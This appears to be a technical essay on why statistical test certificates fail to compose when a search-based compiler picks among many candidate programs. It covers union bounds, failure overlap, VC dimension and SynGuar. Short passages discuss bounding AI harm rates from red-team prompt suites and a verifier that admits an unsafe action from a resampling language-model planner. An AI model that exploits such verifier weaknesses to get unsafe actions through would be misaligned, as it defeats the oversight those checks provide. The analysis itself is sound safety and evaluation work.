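# Familywise risk when a compiler searches many candidate artifacts: why per-candidate statistical guarantees do not compose

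## What a clean test record proves about one fixed artifact

A search-based compiler generates many candidate programs for one specification, tests them on sample inputs and keeps those that pass. Its operator may want to ship the surviving program with a certificate, for example that it breaks its specification on at most 1% of inputs. A certificate based on a sample of tests can be false, and familywise risk is the probability that a search issues at least one false certificate. There is a simple formula for the risk for a single program that nobody chose for its test results. The formula can fail for a program picked because it passed, but the methods for handling a search build on it.

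### How a search-based compiler works

An ordinary compiler translates source code into machine code by fixed rules. *Compiler.next* (Cogo, Oliva and Hassan, 2025) uses the term "search-based compiler" for a system that starts from a statement of what the user wants and searches for software that provides it. The system repeatedly runs a candidate on sample tasks, scores the results against "gold labels" (the expected answers), records the best candidate so far and modifies it to produce new ones. It stops after a set number of rounds, at a time limit or when a score reaches a threshold. One existing compiler the paper discusses is DSPy, a framework that tunes the prompts and worked examples of a language-model program against a training set. "Compiler" has the same wide sense here, covering program synthesisers, which construct programs from examples or formal specifications, and optimisers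 that search over prompts or settings.

*AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a compiler that replaces some of an AI agent's steps with small programs. An agent that sorts support tickets, for example, makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and in the paper's measurements each decision cost about 56 millionths of a dollar and took 0.9 seconds. The compiler records the inputs and outputs of the agent's steps and looks for steps where the same input always produced the same output, which was true of 87.1% of the 560 recorded steps in the benchmark. To replace such a step, it first enumerates programs in a language of 17 operations. If none fits, a language model proposes programs, and an evaluator runs each one on every recorded input. An input on which a program gives the wrong output, called a counterexample, guides the next round of proposals. In one run, a counterexample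 eliminated a proposed program that returned the same output for every input. If the search finds no program, the compiler can train a small decision tree or neural network on the records.

AUTO emits a candidate as a finished artifact only if it passes an acceptance gate. The operator declares the gate's thresholds in a contract before compilation starts. The gate replays every distinct recorded input through the candidate, whose output must match the agent's byte for byte unless the contract allows a lower rate of agreement. The verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. The ticket-sorting program matched the agent on 40 of 40 inputs. A routing program, in a run that held out a quarter of the data, matched on 36 of 40, exactly its 90% threshold. A program for assigning priorities failed because the agent had answered some identical inputs differently, which left no single output to match.

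Other recent systems follow the same pattern. *TraceCompiler* (2026) turns recurring agent behaviour into mostly deterministic workflows, and *Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct industrial control programs from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs. All of them raise the question of how much a record like 40 out of 40 proves.

### The zero-violation guarantee

An artifact is a finished, frozen output of the compiler, such as a program, a rule set or a configured model. A violation occurs when the artifact breaks its specification on some input. The violation rate, p, is the probability of a violation on an input drawn from a stated distribution, usually the mix of inputs the artifact will receive in use. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) formally defines the same quantity as one minus the total probability of the inputs on which the program's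 output is acceptable. The violation rate weights failing inputs by how often they occur, so a program with a known bug can still have a very low rate, whereas a proof of correctness would have to show that no failing input exists.

The tolerance, ε, is the highest violation rate the user accepts. The error budget, δ, is the highest accepted probability that the certification procedure issues a false certificate, meaning one for an artifact whose violation rate exceeds ε. The running example uses ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

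The procedure is to run the artifact on n independent inputs and to certify it only if there are no violations. An artifact with violation rate p passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. An artifact whose rate is above ε therefore passes with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, and the procedure stays within its error budget if

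(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

The zero-violation guarantee is that, at confidence 1 − δ, an artifact with no violations in n independent tests has a violation rate of at most ε. In the running example, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.07, so the procedure needs 299 tests. An artifact with a violation rate of exactly 1% would pass all 298 tests with probability 5.004% and all 299 with probability 4.954%.

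The same result is often stated as a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the model, including the hypothesis under test, were correct. For the hypothesis that the violation rate is ε, a clean record has a p-value of (1 − ε)^n, and the procedure issues a certificate when this is at most δ.

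Solving the formula for the violation rate ε gives 1 − δ^(1/n) as the highest rate compatible with n clean tests at confidence 1 − δ. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and the bound simplifies to ln(1/δ)/n. With δ = 5% the numerator is 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n clean tests is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They credited it to Hanley and restricted it to series of more than 30 patients.

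If AUTO's 40 inputs had been a fresh random sample, passing all 40 would give a 95% upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate (7.5% by the rule of three). A program that fails on one input in fourteen would pass all 40 about 5% of the time, and one that fails on one in forty would do so about 36% of the time.

The number of clean tests depends very differently on the two parameters:

| Tolerance ε | Tests at δ = 5% | Tests at δ = 1% |
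|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Dividing the tolerance by ten multiplies the number of tests by about ten, but dividing the error budget δ by five increases it by only about half, because the number depends on the logarithm of δ. For a failure rate of one in a billion, Ray and Thakkar calculate that sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

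### Zero harms in 520 prompts

The guarantee applies to anything a tester can run repeatedly and score as pass or fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, where testers send an AI model prompts written to elicit harmful output. Here the model is the artifact, and a harmful response is a violation. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest of the eight suites in the study has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on it lowers the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701.

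AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support a claim at the 1% level, which needs 299. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful responses to 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and none to 2,100 prompts 12.2% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, the figures are 94.9% and 81.1%, so a clean record hardly distinguishes such a model from a harmless one. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish the upper bound on the harm rate instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful output.

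### What the 5% refers to

The derivation of a certificate at 95% confidence starts from an artifact with a given violation rate and calculates how often such an artifact would pass. It does not show that this particular artifact has a 5% probability of being bad. Greenland and colleagues explain that, for confidence intervals in general, the confidence level describes a long run of valid applications of the method, not any single interval.

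The share of certificates that are false also depends on the quality of the artifacts tested. Suppose 1,000 unrelated artifacts each take their own 299 tests, and 900 of them have a violation rate just above 1% while the other 100 are flawless. About 45 of the 900 pass, along with all 100 flawless ones, so roughly 31% of the certificates are false. If 100 were bad and 900 flawless, about 0.5% of the certificates would be false. The same procedure passes about 5% of the bad artifacts in both cases.

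Calculating the probability that this artifact is bad requires a prior, a distribution over violation rates that describes what the tester believed before the tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) compares the two approaches for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The design requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands, and the utility wanted to demonstrate this at 99% confidence. The formula above gives 4,603 demands without a failure. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, gives 4,602. Only the Bayesian result is a probability statement about the failure rate itself.

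The close agreement comes from the uniform prior, and there is no general reason to hold that prior. It gives even odds that the software fails on more than half of all demands. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when no event has occurred, and that an upper 95% bound, adopted out of caution, can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. Littlewood and Wright similarly worry that someone who approves the reactor software and then treats its failure rate as 0.001 ignores the remaining 1% probability that the rate is higher, anywhere up to 1.

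### The conditions behind the formula

The step from 1 − p to (1 − p)^n requires independent inputs. Test authors often write many variants of one template, and an artifact that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean record more likely to occur by luck.

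The test inputs must also come from the distribution specified in the certificate. Without an assumption linking test inputs to deployment inputs, a clean record places no limit on the violation rate in deployment, because failures may occur on inputs that are rare in the tests but common in use. In the reactor case, the parties had agreed that the utility's simulator produced statistically representative demands. Few compilers have anything comparable. Jaber and Jaber acknowledge that they designed their inputs themselves, 20 to 40 for each type of task, rather than taking them from production traffic. Recordings can also be incomplete. In one *Trace2ST* example, the recording of a controller gave only a minimum duration for a timer. The reconstructed program assumed 1 second when the true value was 1.5. It matched the recording exactly, but its agreement with held-out recordings was 0.70.

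The bound also depends on the checker, the code or person that decides whether an output counts as a violation. If the checker misses half of all violations, 299 clean tests support a bound of 2% rather than 1%. A checker can also correctly apply the wrong specification. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes the soundness of a checker, which concerns the formal specification, from the fidelity of that specification to what the engineers require. Testing against the formal specification cannot reveal a lack of fidelity. For example, AUTO's gate compares a candidate with the agent it replaces, so a candidate that reproduces the agent's mistakes passes.

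Finally, the artifact must have been fixed before anyone saw the test results. The derivation treats p as a constant while the test inputs vary at random. If the results influenced the choice of artifact, p also depends on the inputs, and (1 − p)^n is no longer the probability of a clean record. Tan accordingly states the 299-test figure only for an acceptance rule that was not selected using the same data. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system that keeps retaking the 4,603-demand test will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate, even without repairs.

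AUTO's search violates this condition in its ordinary mode. The gate replays each candidate on the same recorded inputs it used to eliminate earlier proposals, so the 7.2% bound does not apply to a candidate's score of 40 out of 40.

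## How choosing among candidates weakens the guarantee

When a compiler picks an artifact because it passed, the chance of a false certificate can exceed the error budget, even if the tests are random, independent and correctly scored. The increase depends mainly on how many candidates are bad and how much their failures overlap.

### The order of the quantifiers

Write p(a) for the violation rate of an artifact a. The guarantee for fixed artifacts is a per-artifact statement:

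for every artifact a with p(a) > ε: P(a passes all n tests) ≤ δ.

An operator who picks from a set C of candidates after seeing the results needs a search-wide statement:

P(there is an artifact a in C with p(a) > ε that passes all n tests) ≤ δ.

In the per-artifact statement, "for every artifact" stands outside the probability, so the statement bounds how often random tests would mislead about one fixed artifact. The search-wide statement has "there is an artifact" inside the probability and bounds how often a draw of the tests would mislead about at least one candidate. The search-wide statement implies the per-artifact one for every member of C, but the reverse does not hold.

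Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, explain why the guarantee weakens for functions fitted to data. For any fixed function, the unlucky samples, on which its measured error is misleadingly low, have a small total probability of at most δ. Different functions can have different unlucky samples, so the samples that are unlucky for at least one of two functions can have a total probability of up to 2δ. With enough functions, almost every sample is unlucky for some function, and a search for low measured error tends to find that function.

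Their extreme case is a function that is right on every point of the sample and wrong everywhere else. For a compiler, this is a lookup table that stores the 299 test inputs with their expected outputs and returns nonsense for any other input. It passes every test, but its violation rate is close to 100% if no single input is common in use. The per-artifact statement remains true, because a table written before the tests were drawn would have had almost no chance of passing them. A search with access to the tests, however, can produce the table after the draw.

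### How fast the risk grows

Suppose that the compiler fixes K candidates before the tests and that each has a violation rate just above 1%. Each passes 299 tests with probability q = 0.99^299, or 0.0495. If the results are independent, all K candidates fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the familywise risk is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

This probability is about 0.40 for 10 candidates and 0.99 for 100. With 14 or more candidates, a false certificate is more likely than not. Good candidates cannot receive a false certificate, so in a mixed pool K counts only the bad ones. If the compiler ships a single passing candidate from a mixed pool, that candidate may be good, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of shipping a bad one.

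Independence holds exactly when every candidate gets its own fresh tests, even if the K candidates are copies of one program. This is why the reactor software that Littlewood and Wright discussed would eventually pass if testers kept running fresh tests on it.

The inflation is much weaker for artifacts far above the tolerance. The table gives the chance that at least one of K independent candidates passes 299 tests, for three violation rates:

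| Candidates K | Rate 1% | Rate 2% | Rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.24% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 2.4% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 21.2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90.8% | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 19.6% |

If every candidate is slightly too unreliable, a search over 100 of them will almost certainly pass one. If every candidate fails on 5% of inputs, a search over 100 has almost no chance of passing one, but a search over a million has about a one in five chance.

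All these figures assume that the compiler, unlike AUTO's, did not use the tests to write the candidates. If it did, a candidate's chance of passing can be far above q, and the lookup table is certain to pass.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe the same growth in a control system. An untrusted generator, such as a language-model planner, proposes actions, and a verifier admits or rejects each one. In their example, the state of the system is a list of numbers, one for each available action, and an action is unsafe if its number is zero or more. The verifier reads each number with standard normal error and admits an action if the reading is below a cutoff. Suppose every number is 1, so every action is unsafe. With a cutoff of −0.645, the verifier admits a given action only if the error is below −1.645, which happens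 5% of the time.

The generator now submits one action after another, and the system executes the first one admitted. The chance that it executes an unsafe action is 0.40 with 10 actions and 0.92 with 50. The generator need not be adversarial; it only has to propose a different action after each rejection. Wan and colleagues write that "per-candidate calibration simply measures the wrong event". The relevant event is the verifier admitting at least one unsafe action, and they prove that limiting its probability also protects against an arbitrary proposer.

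### Candidates that share test inputs

Compilers usually run all candidates on the same inputs, so the results are rarely independent. The union bound still limits the familywise risk to min(1, Kq), because the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The risk also cannot fall below q, the risk from a single bad candidate. Wan and colleagues note that the risk stays at q under full dependence and reaches min(1, Kq) when the passing events are disjoint, meaning that no two candidates can pass together.

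What happens between these limits depends on which inputs each candidate fails on. Take two artifacts that each fail on 1% of inputs and behave the same way every time they receive the same input. Let u be the probability that a random input makes at least one of them fail. Both artifacts pass only if no test is such an input, which has probability (1 − u)^n. Adding their separate chances of passing counts this case twice, so the chance that at least one passes is

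2(1 − 0.01)^n − (1 − u)^n.

For 299 tests this gives:

| Overlap of the failing inputs | u | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1% | 5.0% |
| 90% shared | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Half shared | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| None shared | 2% | 9.7% |

Two independent results would also give 9.7%. For ten candidates, the same calculation has to correct for pairs, triples and larger groups that pass together. If no two of them fail on the same input, the familywise risk is 40.1%, compared with 39.8% under independence. Shared tests therefore lower the risk only when candidates fail on the same inputs, and then they lower it a lot. If 100 candidates fall into five families, with identical failing inputs within each family and none in common between families, the risk is about 22%, the same as for five candidates.

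The risk reaches its upper limit of Kq only in the unusual case where no two bad candidates can pass together. An example is a test on a single input, drawn from 20 equally likely ones, with 20 candidates that are each correct on only one input, different for each candidate. Every candidate has a violation rate of 95% and passes with probability 5%, but whichever input is drawn, one of them passes. This cannot happen with 299 shared tests and violation rates near 1%, because two such candidates together fail on at most about 2% of inputs, so both pass at least 0.24% of the time. For ten such candidates with no failing inputs in common, the union bound of 49.5% overstates the risk by about nine percentage points.

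Real programs written to one specification often fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers independently implemented the decision logic of a missile interceptor. The new study used 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screen of 200 random tests, and Ron and colleagues ran these on a million more inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

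Only 21 of the 48 programs failed on any of the million inputs. These form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs spanned different agents and languages. The most common cause was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. They compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each program failed. The overlap was significantly larger than expected in 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, while changing the prompting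 strategy made almost no difference.

Both studies concern N-version programming, which runs several programs at once and takes a majority vote. Overlapping failures make a vote less reliable, but they reduce the familywise risk of a search. A compiler that samples one model 100 times probably produces far fewer than 100 distinct sets of failing inputs, in which case the independence formula overstates its risk. However, the operator can seldom claim this lower risk. Candidates that passed every test have shown no failures to compare, so the operator cannot tell from the test results alone whether their hidden failures coincide.

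### What a passing candidate is worth

Familywise risk concerns the whole search, but an operator also wants to know whether the selected artifact is good. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are perfect and 990 have a violation rate just above 1%. All 10 perfect candidates pass 299 tests, and so do about 49 of the others. About 83% of the candidates that pass therefore have a violation rate above 1%.

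*A constructive approach to selective risk control* (Gao, Hu and Zhao, 2024) states that limiting the average error over all decisions does not limit the average error over the selected ones. If every candidate is bad, every certificate is false. The expected share of false certificates, counted as zero when nothing passes, then equals the probability that at least one candidate passes. If the results are independent, this probability approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

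Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for what a passing candidate is worth. Let g be the share of good candidates, τ the probability that a good one passes and f the probability that a bad one does. The share of good candidates among those that pass is

τg / (τg + f(1 − g)).

With g = 1%, τ = 1 and f = 0.0495, this is 17%. Drawing more candidates from the same generator does not raise it. Iyengar also calculates the chance of a good outcome when candidates and their results are independent and the system picks at random among those that pass. In the example, a search over 10 candidates ships a perfect program 7.7% of the time, a bad one 37.9% of the time and nothing otherwise. With 100 candidates, the figures are 16.9% and 82.9%. The chance of shipping a perfect program rises only because the longer search almost always ships something.

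*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of odds. Passing multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by τ/f, which is about 20 here. The multiplier depends on the tests and on how bad the bad candidates are, while the starting odds depend on the generator:

| Good candidates before testing | Bad candidates among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 50% | 4.7% |

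The programs in the interceptor experiment came from a much better pool. Of the 48 that passed the 200-test screen, 47 failed on at most 0.1% of the million inputs. The remaining program failed on 10,469, slightly more than 1%, and a program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. The screen was weaker than one with 299 tests, but the pool contained few programs close to the 1% limit that could pass it by chance.

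A generator's success rate can vary widely between specifications, and the average doesn't show this. In data that Iyengar analysed, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If the rate were 27% on every problem, then with a multiplier of 20, about 12% of passing answers would be wrong. On the 44 hard problems, nearly every passing answer would be wrong.

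Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in code generation. They generated many solutions per task, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original unit tests, and checked the accepted ones against a much larger hidden test suite. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some weak models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single untested attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could make those models match it. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. The unit tests were a fixed set with limited coverage rather than a random sample of inputs, and the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

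The operator does not know the share of good candidates but can see how many pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the more attempts the generator needed to produce it, and reports measurements that agree. The same reasoning gives a rough check on a search over 1,000 candidates with 299 tests each, where at most about 50 bad candidates pass on average. If 900 candidates pass, bad ones should make up no more than about one in 18, but if only 59 pass, most of them could be bad.

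The 83% figure applies when the bad candidates make different mistakes. If all 990 fail on the same inputs, they pass together in about 5% of searches, and in the rest only the 10 perfect candidates pass. The average number of bad candidates that pass is still 49, but a program picked at random from those that pass is bad in only about 4.9% of searches.

### Many requirements for one artifact

Running many tests does not by itself increase the risk. Suppose one fixed artifact must meet several requirements, such as returning correct results, revealing no private data and answering within a second. The operator tests each requirement on 299 random inputs and issues a certificate only if the artifact passes every test. The chance of a false certificate is still at most 5%, however many requirements there are.

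Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply this result, known as the intersection–union test, to the release of updated machine-learning models. They require that an update does not perform much worse than the current model on any of several "slices", such as languages or customer groups. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the artifact is bad. Then it violates at least one requirement by more than the tolerance. Pick one such requirement and call it r.
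2. A certificate requires the artifact to pass every test, including the test for r.
3. The artifact passes the test for r with probability at most δ. The probability that it passes all the tests cannot be larger.

The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent or δ to be divided by their number, because a false certificate can occur only if one particular test goes wrong. When a search may certify any candidate that passes, each bad candidate adds another test whose error could produce a false certificate. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 bad candidates, uncorrected selection released one of them in 97.5% of trials.

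Testing can inflate the error rate even for a single artifact. If the operator accepts it after a clean result on any one of several test suites, rather than requiring clean results on all of them, a bad artifact gets several chances to pass. Zhang and colleagues point out the same issue in clinical trials, where showing that a drug works on every required endpoint is different from picking one endpoint on which it succeeded.

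Strict requirements can also reject good artifacts. An artifact that violates a requirement on 0.1% of inputs passes all 299 tests about 74% of the time. If it violates each of three requirements at that rate, and the results are independent, it is certified 41% of the time. With ten requirements, it is certified 5% of the time. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on handwritten digits, every proposed update failed certification because only 35 to 37 examples were available for each digit, so the system kept the old model each time.

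A search can combine both structures, with many candidates that must each meet many requirements. The intersection–union argument then covers the requirements within each candidate, so the error budget needs adjusting only for the number of candidates.

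## How many tests a search of a given size needs

A compiler that chooses among many candidates can keep its familywise risk within the error budget by running more tests. Suppose it fixes K candidates before it sees any results and runs all of them on the same n inputs. Each bad candidate passes every test with probability below (1 − ε)^n, and at most K candidates are bad. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bad candidate passes is at most K(1 − ε)^n, which is within the error budget if

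n ≥ ln(K/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

This is the formula for a single artifact with δ/K in place of δ. It holds however much the candidates' failures overlap. It also covers all candidates with clean records at once, so the operator can choose among them for any reason, such as speed.

The table gives the number of tests needed for the running example. The last column fixes n at 299 and solves the formula for ε, which gives 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n). This is the smallest ε that 299 tests without a failure can support.

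| Candidates K | Tests for a 1% tolerance | Upper bound after 299 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 528 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 757 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 986 | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 5.5% |

Each tenfold increase in K adds about 229 tests, so a search over a million candidates needs only 5.6 times as many tests as a single artifact. The total computation grows faster, because each candidate has to run on the test inputs. But the compiler can drop a candidate at its first violation, so one that fails on 5% of inputs runs only 20 tests on average.

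The formula splits the error budget equally among candidates, but the shares can be unequal. An operator who cannot fix K beforehand can use a schedule of shrinking shares.

### Why the logarithm is necessary

In general, the ln K term cannot be removed, even by a sharper argument that accounts for the overlap between failures, which the union bound ignores. Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equally common groups and each of 100 artifacts fails on a different group. Every artifact then has a violation rate of 1%, so if the tolerance is just below 1%, all of them are bad.

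An artifact passes every test until one comes from its group, so a false certificate remains possible until the tests have covered all 100 groups. Finding how many tests this takes is the coupon-collector problem, in which a collector draws random coupons until the set is complete. A set of 100 coupons takes 519 draws on average, because the last few missing coupons take many draws to find. After 299 tests, about five groups are still missing on average. Reducing the chance of any missing group to 5% takes 754 tests, three fewer than the union bound requires.

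At most 100 artifacts can each fail on a separate 1% of inputs, but a search over more artifacts can still need nearly as many tests as the union bound gives. Suppose each input contains 1,000 unrelated fields, and each of 1,000 artifacts mishandles a different field 1% of the time. The artifacts' results are then independent, and the search needs 983 tests, compared with 986 from the union bound.

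A better rule for choosing among the passing candidates does not always help either. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* with a variant of the coupon-collector example. In the terms used here, there are 101 groups and 101 artifacts, and one unknown group never occurs in use. The artifact that fails only on that group never fails in use, but no rule can reliably choose it until the tests have covered the other 100 groups.

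The compiler could avoid this problem by shipping something outside the family. In the example, a majority vote of any three artifacts would never be wrong, because no two fail on the same input.

Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, identifies the families with this problem by their star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs where, for each input, some other artifact in the family differs from one fixed reference artifact on that input and no other in the set. If the star number is finite, the error of every passing artifact has a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever the input distribution. If it is infinite, the best such bound shrinks only in proportion to ln(n)/n.

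### Counting every program in the language

So far, the compiler has had to fix its candidates before testing. It can avoid this by letting K count every program the search could return, rather than only those it tried. The union bound then covers all of them in advance, so the search may use the test results in any way.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), state this result for any finite class of programs and any method that returns a member consistent with all n examples. They credit it to their earlier paper *Occam's razor* (1987) and to a book by Vladimir Vapnik. Their bound, n ≥ ln(K/δ)/ε for a class of size K, is slightly larger than the exact formula because it replaces (1 − ε)^n with the simpler upper bound e^(−εn). For 1,000 programs, it gives 991 tests instead of 986.

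AUTO's language of 17 operations, for example, has about 1.4 million sequences of five operations. If the compiler could return only such sequences, with no constants to choose, 1,708 random tests would be enough for a 1% tolerance. Passing all of 40 random tests, the number of inputs in AUTO's ticket-sorting example, would support an upper bound no better than 35%.

The number of tests needed also depends on program length. There are at most 2^B programs of B bits, so each additional bit adds about 69 tests in the running example. The bound therefore gives no assurance about a lookup table, because each test result the table stores adds at least one bit, which requires about 69 more tests. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter, generalizes this by allowing the returned program to grow with the number of examples m, but no faster than m^β for some β below 1. With enough examples, any method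 that meets this condition achieves the required error rate.

Programs that behave identically on every input pass or fail together, so the union bound needs to count them only once. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, apply this to language models that store and process numbers at reduced precision. If all implementations start with equal shares of the error budget, their bound gives each behaviour a share proportional to the number of implementations that produce it.

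One small experiment ran all 19,683 three-by-three matrices with three possible weights per entry, each at two levels of precision, on all 125 possible inputs. Pooling the implementations that behaved identically reduced the penalty for one behaviour from 15.265 to 11.943 bits. This is equivalent to dividing K by ten, which would reduce the number of tests needed in the running example by 229. For larger programs, it is hard to prove that two behave identically on every input, since agreement on the tests is not enough.

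### Counting the programs that remain

A realistic programming language contains far too many programs for this method, and a language with recursive rules contains infinitely many. Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SYNGUAR*, avoid the problem by counting only after a few examples have eliminated most of the language. Their system, SynGuar, works with program synthesisers that learn from examples. It has two phases:

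1. SynGuar requests random examples and, after each batch, computes an upper limit on the number of programs that still match all of them.
2. When a stopping rule ends this phase, it puts the current count into the formula of Blumer and colleagues and requests that many fresh examples. It returns any program that matches both the old and the new examples, or nothing if none does.

The guarantee holds because the first phase fixes the list of remaining programs before the fresh examples arrive. The examples from the first phase can therefore guide the search freely, but they do not count towards the number the formula requires.

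In one task, the program had to find the first four words in a string and put commas between them. The tolerance was 5% and the error budget was 2%. After one example, about 10^42 programs still matched the data, and the formula would have required 2,018 more examples. After 12 examples, only 18 programs matched, and the formula required 137 more, for a total of 149. With the running example's 1% tolerance and 5% error budget, the exact formula would require 586 fresh examples for the same 18 programs.

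If SynGuar stops shrinking the list too early, the second phase is long, but if it stops too late, it wastes examples on eliminating the last few programs. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the search succeeds and the batches are small enough, their default stopping rule uses at most twice as many examples as the best possible rule of this kind would on the same sequence.

A synthesiser can count the programs without listing them. One of the two stores them as a graph, adding the counts where the graph offers alternatives and multiplying them where an operation combines several parts. An overestimate only increases the number of examples needed.

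With a tolerance of 5% and an error budget of 2%, the two versions of SynGuar needed an average of 197 examples on 16 string-processing tasks and 357 on another 59. On the 16 tasks, SynGuar's program was exactly correct in 481 of 512 runs, compared with 176 when the same synthesiser was given four random examples. The other 31 SynGuar programs may still have met the guarantee, which allows errors on up to 5% of inputs.

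More expressive languages require more examples. For targets that needed no conditional statements, returning a program from the class without conditionals took between 141 and 419 examples. Returning one from the class with a single conditional took 1,166 more on average.

### Families with infinitely many members

A program with a numerical setting, such as a threshold, belongs to an infinite family, but the family can produce only finitely many patterns of yes-or-no answers on n inputs. The growth function gives the largest number of patterns for each n. For example, programs that flag payments above a threshold can divide n payments of different sizes in only n + 1 ways.

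The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern. It is 1 for the threshold program, because no threshold flags the smaller of two payments without flagging the larger. Beyond d inputs, the growth function increases at most roughly as n^d, instead of doubling with each input.

The number of patterns cannot simply replace K, because the patterns depend on the same inputs that serve as tests. The usual proof deals with this by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one, which makes the constants larger. For a yes-or-no program that matches every example, Blumer and colleagues prove that the following number of tests is enough:

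max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

In the running example, this gives 8,276 tests for d = 1. The bound has to hold for every input distribution, every family of dimension d and every way of choosing among the passing programs, so it can be very loose for a particular case. Blumer and colleagues illustrate this with a program that learns which men have a "medium build". The true rule is a range of weights and a range of heights, which together form a rectangle on a graph. Such rectangles have VC dimension 4, for which the general formula gives 33,102 examples.

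A direct argument for one specific method, which draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, requires only 1,753 examples. The method can err only by leaving out part of the true rectangle along its four sides. Suppose each side has a strip just inside it whose probability is a quarter of the error tolerance. If every strip contains an example, the total error is within the tolerance. The union bound therefore needs to cover only four events, one for each strip that might contain no example, even though there are infinitely many rectangles.

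For finite families, the VC bound sometimes requires fewer tests than counting and sometimes more. Both cases occur among programs that add up weighted yes-or-no inputs and compare the total with a threshold. With v inputs there are between 2^(v(v−1)/2) and 2^(v²) different programs, but the VC dimension is at most v + 1. At the running example's tolerance, counting requires at most about 690,000 tests for 100 inputs, while the VC formula requires 836,000. For 1,000 inputs, counting requires more than 34 million tests and the VC formula requires 8.3 million.

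If the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for a language that can express lookup tables of any size, no number of tests is enough for every distribution. If the dimension is a finite d, *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues) proves that any learning method needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε in the worst case. Wang and colleagues chose counting for SynGuar partly because the VC dimension of string-processing programs is hard to calculate.

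### The scenario approach

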